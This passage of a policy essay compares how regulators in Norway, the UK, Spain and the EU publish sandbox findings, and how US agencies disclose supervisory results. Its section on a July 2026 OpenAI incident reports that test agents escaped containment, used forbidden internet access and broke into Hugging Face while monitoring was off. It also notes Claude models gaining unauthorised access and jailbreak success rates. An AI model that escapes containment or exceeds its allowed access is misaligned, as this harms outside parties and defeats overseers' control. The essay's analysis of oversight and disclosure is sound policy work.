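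The lack of follow-up also matters to other firms. An exit report records what the regulator advised, but readers also want to know whether the advice worked once the system had real users. Without that information, a mistaken recommendation could stay on the authority's website for years with nothing to distinguish it from a sound one.

The study's evidence on these points is thin. Paul and Åm read the project plans, exit reports, annual reports and seminar transcripts, and interviewed three officials between August and October 2024. They set out to understand how the authority saw its role, and interviewed no participants and no firms outside the sandbox. Their evidence is enough to establish that some officials felt the conflict, but not whether the authority enforced the law less strictly as a result.

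### What outsiders get to read

The three programmes made very different documents out of broadly similar work.

| | Norway | United Kingdom | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for participants | Workshops and discussion on a few agreed legal questions | A written answer to the applicant's question | Training, advice and simulated assessments against the AI Act |
| Who settles the regulator's position | The data protection authority | Every regulator that the question involves | The government's digital secretariat, with contributions from participants, experts and likely supervisory authorities |
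| What it publishes | A plan and a detailed exit report for each named project | Eight anonymised case studies | Sixteen general guides |
| Legal force | None, and the authority can still enforce the law | None | None |

Norwegian exit reports come closest to the published reasons in the Snap decision. Each names the participant, sets out the legal question and explains the answer, sometimes at length. Officials said 10 to 12 pages of the PrevBot report covered whether the police could train a model on real court cases. Every report describes itself as guidance only. A participant may ignore the advice, and the authority accepts no responsibility if someone who follows it still breaks the law.

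That disclaimer limits how far another firm can rely on a report, but it probably also makes the reports better. Officials told Paul and Åm that they often entered a project without knowing the answer, and wanted to set out the considerations they had discussed. A formal decision would have forced them to choose one answer or say nothing.

The British regulators removed the names. How much of the reasoning remains useful without them depends on what it was about. If the NTNU report had called NTNU "a large university", the student's email would be just as instructive. Changing "M365 Copilot" to "an AI office assistant" would do more damage, because the problem arose from exactly which files and messages the software could read. A reader with a different assistant would no longer know whether the finding applied. Removing the names would also prevent readers from finding out later that the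 university had decided against full deployment.

Anonymity also makes it harder to check the regulator. Readers can't ask why two competitors received different answers if they don't know who the companies are. But anonymity lets a small company admit its confusion without revealing it to customers, so more companies may come forward. That may well justify anonymity for a start-up among thousands. Removing a frontier developer's name would hardly disguise it, though, because there are only a handful of such companies.

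Spain's guidance is the least tied to individual cases. Its 16 guides comprise two introductions, 13 technical guides on matters such as risk management and cybersecurity, and a checklist tool. AESIA describes them as the result of the sandbox's work and experience. But according to the introductory guide (AESIA, 2025), officials wrote earlier versions before the project began, to help participants understand the law. Participants, consultants, outside experts and several likely supervisory authorities then contributed to the published versions. Readers cannot tell which advice came from watching 12 companies struggle with the requirements and which predates the sandbox.

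The guides illustrate their advice with invented systems, including a smart insulin pump and a tool that estimates whether a complaint to the police is false. Invented examples can still show clearly where a rule applies. If police began using the complaint tool to judge the truthfulness of people under investigation, that could count as a substantial modification of the system. AESIA treats a camera system as high-risk if it recognises employees to record their working hours, but not if it only verifies a worker's identity at the door.

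Invented examples and general advice leave out the awkward details of real projects. People who invent an example usually choose facts that fit their point. Readers don't learn, for example, that a company proposed one way of keeping logs, that the regulator rejected it, and that a cheaper method turned out to be enough. When officials merge 12 projects into general advice, readers lose the comparison between a rejected version and an accepted one, which made the Snap decision so informative.

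Schauer would see some benefit in basing a guide on many cases, since no single vivid case would dominate it. General guides are also easier to keep current. AESIA promises to update its guides periodically as technical standards and European guidance develop, whereas a regulator that rewrote an old exit report would be falsifying a record. It would be better to publish both guides and exit reports, with each guide citing the projects behind its advice. Norway's authority does something like this. It uses examples from sandbox projects to develop guidelines and leaves the exit reports online.

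### The price of a published case

The British Hub cost £256,009 to set up and £1,013,239 to run for a year, a total of £1,269,248. That averages about £159,000 for each of its eight case studies.

That figure overstates the cost of publication, because the money also paid for advice to 20 applicants, a marketing agency, website changes, video production and an outside evaluation. The total comes to about £63,000 per applicant helped. The DRCF does not separate out the cost of writing up the case studies, which a regulator deciding whether to publish would need to know. If it was a tenth of the total, each case study cost around £16,000 and would have paid for itself once eight other firms had each saved £2,000 in legal advice. If each case study had to recover the full £159,000, about 80 firms would need to save that £2,000.

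The Norwegian budget implies a cost of a similar order of magnitude. It grew from 3 million kroner in 2020 to 9.2 million in 2022, when the government made the funding permanent. At four projects a year, the 2022 budget is 2.3 million kroner per project, or a little under £200,000 at the exchange rate of the time. This too covers much more than writing reports. A typical project takes half of a manager's time and involves two other specialists, such as a lawyer and a technologist, and the authority also produces seminars, podcasts and newsletters.

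Neither budget accounts for the other work officials could have done. In 2023 the Norwegian authority had 68 staff for more than 4,200 new cases, and carried out 119 inspections. One official told Paul and Åm that, to run the sandbox, the authority had passed over cases that deserved enforcement. Inspections can also deter other firms, so publishing guidance is worthwhile only if it achieves more than the enforcement it displaces.

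Delay is the other drawback. The British Hub aimed to answer within eight weeks, but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, about 1.7 to 3 times the target. The DRCF gives several reasons. Some applicants did not know enough about the law to ask a precise question, so officials had to help them write one. Some regulators were still developing their own policy on the point. Every regulator involved also had to sign off the draft advice, and their procedures and appetites for risk differed.

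The Hub sped up one step by drafting case studies alongside the advice instead of waiting until the advice was finished. Directors from the four regulators also met every fortnight to settle disagreements. These measures are sensible, but joint approval still tends to be slow, and it may push the text towards whatever the most cautious regulator can accept. An answer that takes five months may still be useful to a small company choosing a database, but a developer that releases a new model every few months might have moved on to the next one by then.

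### Help for participants and help for everyone else

There is reasonable evidence that the programmes helped their participants. An evaluation that the DRCF commissioned from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, a consultancy, drew on interviews, documents and feedback. British participants reported that they understood the requirements better, felt more confident and saved time and money. One said that without the advice it would have launched in the UK unaware of what rules existed. Another made the UK a priority market after receiving guidance. These are participants' own accounts of a free service, with no comparison group, so they probably overstate its benefits somewhat, but several months of attention from specialist officials very likely helped to some extent.

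The regulators learned too. British officials reported that they understood emerging technologies better and cooperated more easily with one another. Norwegian officials hoped their sandbox experience would help them ask sharper questions on inspections, though they gave Paul and Åm no example of that happening yet. They had used lessons from the sandbox in the authority's comments on proposed legislation, which is one way a case can affect outsiders who never read the report.

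There is almost no evidence about how the guidance affects other firms. The DRCF states that its case studies reached additional businesses, but does not count them or say what they did. Its marketing campaign produced 3.1 million impressions on LinkedIn and a 197% rise in web searches for the Hub, but these figures measure awareness of the service, not changes in firms' risk assessments. AESIA observed that its guides were helping participants prepare for the law, and inferred that they could be of "tremendous use" to Spanish companies generally. That may be true, but participants also had training, expert advisers and a simulated assessment, while other companies have only the guides.

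Norway's slogan about helping many by helping one is likewise a criterion for choosing projects, and nobody seems to have measured whether the chosen projects do help many. The NTNU case would be a good place to start, because an evaluator could ask other Norwegian public bodies whether they read the report before buying Copilot and what they did differently because of it.

### Exit reports under the EU's AI Act

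The AI Act will make such programmes much more common because it requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

When a project ends, the national authority must give the participant an exit report. The participant has good reason to want one because, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, authorities and the independent bodies that assess high-risk products must take it "positively into account" to speed up the assessment. The report may be published on the EU's public platform only if the participant and the national authority both explicitly agree. Even the European Commission needs the participant's agreement to see it.

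Norway also asks for consent to publication, but as a condition of entry, before anyone knows what the project will find. The AI Act lets a company decide after it knows the results. Suppose that 100 projects finish, 60 smoothly and 40 with a serious fault, and that 90% of the first group agree to publication but only 25% of the second. Readers would get 54 reassuring reports and 10 troubling ones. They would see serious faults in 16% of the published projects, although 40% of all projects had them, and would miss most of the cases that show where the boundary lies. These percentages are invented, but companies whose projects reveal serious faults seem very likely to agree less often.

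The European Commission must adopt an implementing act, a more detailed regulation, on how the sandboxes work. A draft of that act, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), would reduce the problem. An exit report would have to describe the main regulatory questions and how the project resolved them, good practices and tools that others could replicate, and any serious incidents. The authority would have to publish the report if the participant agreed, so it could no longer veto publication. A separate paragraph would let the authority publish key findings that contain no confidential information. Participants would identify confidential material in the project plan at the start, and the rest would be presumed open to disclosure.

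The draft does not make clear whether an authority could use that second paragraph against the participant's wishes. The EDPS (2026), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, asked the Commission to clarify whether the paragraph applies only when a participant has refused to publish the full report. If it does apply after a refusal, other companies could at least learn the main lesson. Otherwise, they will depend on whatever the national authority can put in its annual report.

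Under the draft, authorities choosing cases would also have to consider, among other things, the potential for regulatory learning and whether it could be scaled up, which is fairly close to the Norwegian test. They would also weigh a proposal's maturity and "economic viability". The EDPS objected that authorities may find viability impossible to judge and that the AI Act never mentions it. The criterion could also limit learning, because a commercially unviable product can raise a question that many viable ones share. The EDPS comments also suggest building some sandboxes around a technology instead of a sector. A project on why language models invent facts would be relevant to both hospitals and banks, while a project limited to one sector might identify only the problem's effects in that sector.

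A product already on the market would qualify only if its developer planned to modify it substantially. Snap could have brought My AI to such a sandbox in January 2023, before the launch that drew the ICO's attention, but afterward only if it planned major changes. Small companies would get priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones might have to pay a fee.

In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) noted that the Commission had not yet adopted the final act, and warned that companies might choose whichever national sandbox was least strict. The Digital Omnibus has since required the act to also cover governance and coordination between national and EU authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, so the final rules on publication may differ from the draft too. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed common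 principles for regulatory sandboxes of every kind, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports. These principles are a non-binding recommendation and cannot replace the act.

The Omnibus also opened a possible route into a sandbox for the largest developers. The text that Parliament approved, included in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), allows the Commission's AI Office to run a sandbox at EU level. It would cover systems that the Office supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A frontier developer's chatbot could therefore qualify in principle, though smaller companies would have priority there as well.

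Much of the benefit of sandbox reports to other firms depends on whether they appear before the technical standards are finished. Those standards were supposed to tell companies how to meet the high-risk requirements, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had finished only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Until they finish the rest, reports on real projects would be among the few detailed guides available. A company that follows a published standard is also presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, a presumption that completing a sandbox does not bring.

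Many of those reports will probably come too late for that. The first large group of high-risk rules applies from 2 December 2027, four months after the new sandbox deadline. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day could take three months to choose participants and, under the draft, another two to write the exit report. If projects last three to six months, as in Norway, its first report would appear between April and July 2028. By then, companies outside the sandbox would have been subject to the rules for four to seven months.

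## What can be disclosed about a handful of frontier developers

A developer that expects officials to publish its mistakes has a reason to tell them less, but other firms can learn only from what becomes public. The research group METR, which tests AI models, faced this problem when it investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators acknowledge that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

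Suppose, as an invented example, that a company volunteers a share s of what officials ought to know, and officials publish a share r of what they receive, so outsiders learn s × r. Suppose also that the company volunteers less as officials publish more, with s = 1 − 0.8r. If officials publish nothing, they learn everything they ought to know and outsiders learn nothing. If they publish everything, both groups learn only 20%. Outsiders learn the most, about 31%, when r is 0.625, and officials then learn half.

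That result depends on the company being able to choose what it hands over. If officials can compel most of the material, so that s = 1 − 0.2r, outsiders see the most, 80%, under full publication. The power to demand documents therefore matters for publication as well as for supervision. The ICO could write candidly about Snap's risk assessments partly because it had legally forced Snap to hand them over.

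### Four ways of handling what officials find

Wills based his proposal for frontier developers on bank supervision, where secrecy is normal. US examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal rules treat the rating and the examination report as the agency's property and prohibit a bank from publishing its own rating. Agencies do publish formal enforcement orders, but most supervisory criticism never leads to one.

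Outsiders sometimes see supervisors' criticism of a firm after a disaster. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review along with confidential letters it had sent to the bank. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for its peers. That information could have helped a bank with similar weaknesses a year earlier.

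The two main justifications for secrecy in bank supervision are that it encourages banks to be candid with supervisors and that it keeps a critical report from starting a run by depositors. The argument about runs hardly applies to AI. Customers and investors might leave a developer after a bad report, but they have no deposits to withdraw all at once. A legislature that copies bank supervision for AI should therefore be cautious about copying all of its secrecy.

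The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also keeps individual examinations confidential, but in 2012 it began to publish pooled findings in a series called *Supervisory Highlights*. An entry typically describes what examiners found at unnamed firms, which law the conduct broke and what the firms had to change. A January 2025 edition dealt partly with credit scoring models, some of which used more than a thousand variables. Examiners had looked for alternative models that would discriminate less, and they told lenders to search for them too. Other lenders could compare their own practices with these findings, but could not learn how large the examined lenders were or how well the alternative models worked in use.

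The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues private letter rulings, in which it tells a taxpayer how the law applies to a particular transaction. It once kept them confidential, although large tax practices built up private collections. Congress opened the rulings to the public in 1976, after lawsuits over access. The taxpayer proposes deletions, the IRS decides on them, and a taxpayer who disagrees can go to court before publication. The published version replaces names with terms such as "Taxpayer" or "Company X". These deletions usually leave the reasoning intact, because it concerns the structure of the transaction more than who took part in it. The statute bars anyone from citing a ruling as precedent, but under Treasury regulations a ruling can help another taxpayer avoid a penalty.

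Drug regulation shows what can happen when the company controls the public account of a regulator's decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a "complete response letter" when it declines to approve a drug in its present form. It long kept most of these letters confidential, so doctors, investors and rival firms depended on what the company announced. Peter Lurie and colleagues, who had access to the letters through the FDA, checked those announcements in a 2015 BMJ study. They divided 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release.

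The press releases matched only 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and 13 press releases matched nothing in their letters. Of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial on safety or efficacy, 19 had a press release that mentioned it. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this. The study gave every statement equal weight, so some of the missing 86% may have been minor, but that can't explain why the deaths were left out.

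In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, citing the BMJ study as a reason. They concerned drugs the agency had since approved, so the first batch left out companies that never fixed the problem. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. The FDA names the company and drug but removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

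| Method | What outsiders can read | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank examination | Formal orders, and occasionally a review after a failure | Ratings and most criticism of banks that are still operating |
| CFPB *Supervisory Highlights* | The conduct, the law and often the correction | The firm, its circumstances and what happened later |
| IRS letter rulings | The facts and legal reasoning of one case | Identifying details and trade secrets |
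| FDA rejection letters | The named product and the regulator's objections | Commercial secrets, and the company's side of the argument |

### Anonymity among four companies

A supervisor of frontier developers could not expect to keep company names secret by copying the CFPB or the IRS. Suppose a published finding contains three details, each true of half the companies in the industry and independent of the others. A randomly chosen company has a one in eight chance of fitting all three. If there are only four companies, the chance that none of the other three fits is 0.875³, or about 67%, and a well-informed reader would then know which company it was. In an industry of 200, it would take nine such details to create about the same risk.

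The supervisor could cut the risk to 12.5% by removing two of the three details. But the details might be that the model was unreleased, that it had unusual hacking skills, and that the company was running it with weaker safeguards than usual. A developer needs to know this to judge whether the finding applies to its own tests.

Failed anonymity can also hurt the wrong company. Readers who know that one of four developers had a serious fault will guess which one, and some will be wrong. A wrongly suspected company might have to publish its own examination results to clear itself, which it would not be free to do under banking rules.

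The FDA's method, which names the company and removes commercially secret or dangerous details, therefore looks more suitable for findings about a single developer. Pooling works better for a fault that officials have found at all four. Companies will probably resist either approach. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law that requires developers to reveal information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A regulator that publishes its reasons would want to decide which facts count as trade secrets before it is in court over one.

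### Findings that would help an attacker

Some findings are dangerous to publish even with the company's name removed. When security researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they routinely tell the maker privately, give it time to write a fix and only then publish. A regulator could do the same with a weakness in a developer's own network.

Weaknesses in AI models don't always fit that routine. Prompts that bypass one model's safeguards may also work on a rival's model, so publishing them can remain dangerous after the first company has fixed the problem. A company that has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the questions in a safety test may also make the test unreliable, because later models could learn the answers in training.

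The regulator can often publish the standard and leave out the weakness. It might explain that a developer had tested its safeguards only in English and should have tested other languages, without printing a prompt that got past them. Even that gives attackers a hint about where to look, so the regulator should usually wait to publish until the developer has made the repair. Other developers might have the same gap in the meantime, but there are so few of them that officials can warn each one privately.

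### What the frontier AI laws provide for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets separate rules for what companies publish and what officials learn. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks but may redact them to protect trade secrets and security. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

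Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires only four things in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

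All of this is exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. That report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the attorney general must produce a similar yearly report about disclosures from developers' employees.

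An aggregated report could show that incidents are becoming more common. It would work poorly as case guidance, because it leaves out the circumstances of each incident and the reporting section does not require officials to explain what the developer should have done. If the office reviews only two incidents in a year, it will also have very little to aggregate, and anyone who follows the news may recognise both.

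New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and issue annual reports. The department also supervises banks, so its staff are used to confidential examinations. Whether the annual reports cover individual cases may depend on how closely the new office follows that practice.

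Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted when the governor signed it. The audits could produce detailed findings that other developers would want to read. But in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena object that some state laws restrict what agencies can share from companies' assessments of internal use, and say such information is far less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They are mainly concerned about sharing with other governments, but they also want officials to be able to inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

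The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. It can also make a company's commitments binding, in an arrangement much like an American consent order. The Act requires it to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions and name the parties, but the AI Act has no equivalent provision. The Commission could still publish its AI Act decisions with trade secrets removed, as it routinely does in competition cases.

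### Government tests of individual models

Two government institutes already publish technical findings about named models. In November 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart reported on joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December they published a report on OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models' biological, cyber and software capabilities before release. The American testers reported that known techniques got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

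The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. That September it published a much more critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek had released the models' weights, so the institute could test them without asking for access. This may explain the difference in tone, since an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has more to lose from a damning report, but rivalry between the two governments may also explain it.

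These reports show that officials can publish useful findings about one company's model without teaching readers how to misuse it. They cover what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, but not whether the developer took adequate care. Another developer reading them learns how a competitor's model scored but still has to work out what score would be good enough.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

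In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table shows what people learned and when, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
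|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had destabilised an internal service, though the responders did not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 16 July | The public | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, which did not know whose it was and had told law enforcement |
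| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff | An alert led them to the agents' activity, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's full technical report, and METR's separate findings |

OpenAI (2026) also informed the maker of a software product in which the agents had found flaws, and the owners of other online services where the agents had used accounts. Revell (2026) reports in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July.

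Probably no American law required OpenAI to report the incident to a safety regulator. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet.

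California's officials agreed that the law did not apply. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The best-known AI safety incident of the year might therefore be missing from the state's first anonymised summary. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

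OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more than the four items on California's form. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed questions about how the company detected the breach, whether it had seen earlier warning signs and what it would change. OpenAI answered many of them in its August report, sometimes to its own discredit. It acknowledged the missed signs in May and said that monitoring software it used on much of its other work was not running on these tests. In a later analysis, OpenAI found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

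The company's account became more informative over time. Its 21 July statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August timeline shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, records that Hugging Face also corrected its account, changing the length of the attack, its description of the datasets and a statement about third parties. Honest investigators make corrections like these, and a regulator that published within a week would probably have had to make them too.

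METR provided some independent checking. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited them to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation in the text. They wrote that it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

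The terms OpenAI and METR agreed on excluded the questions a regulator would care about most. OpenAI restricted the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May, and METR agreed not to examine the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI's candour in August can't fully make up for that, because the only account of whether it responded well is its own. The drug study is a reason to have someone outside OpenAI read the file. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

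Attorneys general from 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A lawsuit can make public documents that a supervisor would keep confidential, but it could also end in a settlement that explains very little.

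The European Commission's inquiry also covers Anthropic, which searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

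As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January. The Commission would first have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research, since both companies' incidents happened during testing. The sources suggested it might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. A published decision on that point alone would help every developer that tests models in Europe.

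### What a useful decision might contain

The following decision and the legal duty in it are hypothetical. The facts come from OpenAI's August account, which a real regulator would have to verify.

**Facts.** The decision would set out who knew what on which date, much as the table above does. It would add what only an official with full access could establish, including why the observations from late May did not reach the people who handled the outage in July, who approved the restart of the tests, and what the approvers had read. It would describe the agents' actions only in enough detail for readers to understand the failure of oversight.

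Suppose the law required developers to take reasonable steps to keep models under test from affecting outside systems. The regulator would explain how it interpreted the "reasonable steps" standard for a model with advanced hacking skills and reduced safeguards. It would also say whether it was judging the company by what developers knew in July or by what everyone has learned since.

The most instructive part of the regulator's reasons would deal with monitoring. OpenAI already had software that could detect this kind of behaviour and used it elsewhere, so the regulator could ask what it would have taken to run it on these tests too. It should also give the company's best answer, which is that the agents relied partly on previously unknown flaws and that the company had tested its restrictions beforehand. The regulator might conclude that the escape itself was hard to foresee but that running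 the tests unmonitored after the signs in May was unreasonable. Another developer could act on that distinction more easily than on a bare finding that "the safeguards were inadequate".

**Remedy.** OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The regulator would say which of these changes it considered necessary and which it merely welcomed. It would then have both the July arrangements and an accepted replacement to compare, like the two versions that made the Snap decision so useful.

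The decision might limit its scope to internal tests of highly capable models with reduced safeguards, and leave open what a start-up should do with a small model. It should also state whether 30 minutes is a minimum for everyone or just what suited one company. Otherwise, cautious lawyers at other companies may copy the number without the reasoning.

The regulator would redact unrepaired flaws, access credentials and commercially sensitive details of training. It could also state, as METR does, whether the redacted material was important to the conclusions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes public records of developers' decisions, suggests that whoever withholds something should give a reason and say how long it will be withheld. A software flaw might stay secret until the maker had fixed it and users had installed the update, while a trade secret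 could need several years. When the period ended, the regulator would have to publish the passage or justify continuing to withhold it.

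## Whether other firms change their practice after reading a published case

Suppose a regulator published the hypothetical decision about OpenAI, and three months later a rival was monitoring all of its internal hacking tests. The rival's engineers might have learned from the decision that one kind of test can go unmonitored without anyone noticing. They might have known that already and acted because managers expected officials to visit them next. Or the managers might have wanted to avoid a similar headline.

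Economists call it a spillover when a firm that was not party to a case changes its conduct because of it. The firm may change because its engineers learned something from the published case, or because it fears punishment or bad publicity. An outsider would see the same change either way, but the case has spread know-how only if the engineers learned something. Fear mostly pushes firms to do what they already know how to do, which helps when the problem is a missing guardrail but much less when nobody is sure what adequate testing looks like. It can also lead a firm to hide its problems better.

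The best studies of spillovers come from other industries. They are better at showing that firms respond than at showing why.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a tiny fraction of workplaces each year. In 2009 its head office told regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA did not publicize the cutoff. A firm with a penalty of $41,000 was therefore probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, except that it was more likely to be in the news.

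In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this accident of policy to study neighbouring workplaces in the same sector. He compared inspections over the following three years at workplaces near a firm just above the cutoff with those at workplaces near a firm just below it.

Regional offices followed the cutoff loosely, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Within 5 kilometres of firms just above it, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection. To estimate the effect of a press release itself, Johnson essentially divides 0.40 by 0.24, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations. The comparison group averaged 2.3, so this matches the reported fall of 73%. The effect was smaller over wider areas.

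| Distance from the publicised firm | Fewer violations per inspection | Average in the comparison group | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% |

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The central estimate is a 73% fall in violations, but Johnson's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19% to a fall of 100%.

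The published abstract also confirms the other well-known figure, that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. This figure is less certain, because a 2017 working paper by Johnson with the same title put it at "at least 40", even though its estimate of the effect within 5 kilometres was almost identical. Johnson got 40 by counting only the 20 or so inspections in a typical group of neighbours, and said this was probably a substantial underestimate because it ignored workplaces farther away and those that OSHA never inspected. The increase to 210 must therefore come mainly from how he converted the effect into inspections. Either figure suggests that press releases are a very efficient way to improve compliance.

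Johnson could observe violations only where OSHA inspected, which is a weakness because a press release might change which workplaces draw complaints. He repeated the analysis with inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and in the working paper the result hardly changed. He also found fewer inspections triggered by deaths or serious injuries, which suggests that firms did more than prepare for inspections.

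### Why the neighbours responded

Johnson tested whether firms were learning OSHA's priorities from the news. If they were, they should mainly have fixed the kinds of violation that the press release described. He found that violations of the standards cited at the publicised firm fell by 0.22 per inspection, and so did violations of all other standards. In the working paper, he concluded from a similar result that there was no evidence of this kind of learning.

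That may be slightly too strong. Violations of the cited standards were less common to begin with, at 0.87 per inspection against 1.45 for the others, so a similar absolute drop was a 25% fall for the cited standards and a 15% fall for the others. The estimates are too imprecise to show that this difference is real, but they are consistent with some learning alongside a general clean-up.

There is stronger evidence that firms change to protect their reputation. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within 10 kilometres in areas where unions were strong, but had no detectable effect where they were weak. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of what organised workers would demand after reading about a similar firm. Customers can also react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost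 Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

Fear of inspectors is harder to rule out. Johnson's main argument against it is that the publicised firms themselves improved more than firms with nearly identical penalties and no press release, although both groups had just received the same reminder that OSHA enforces its rules. But that result comes from a small sample and loses statistical significance when he leaves out inspections triggered by complaints, referrals or accidents.

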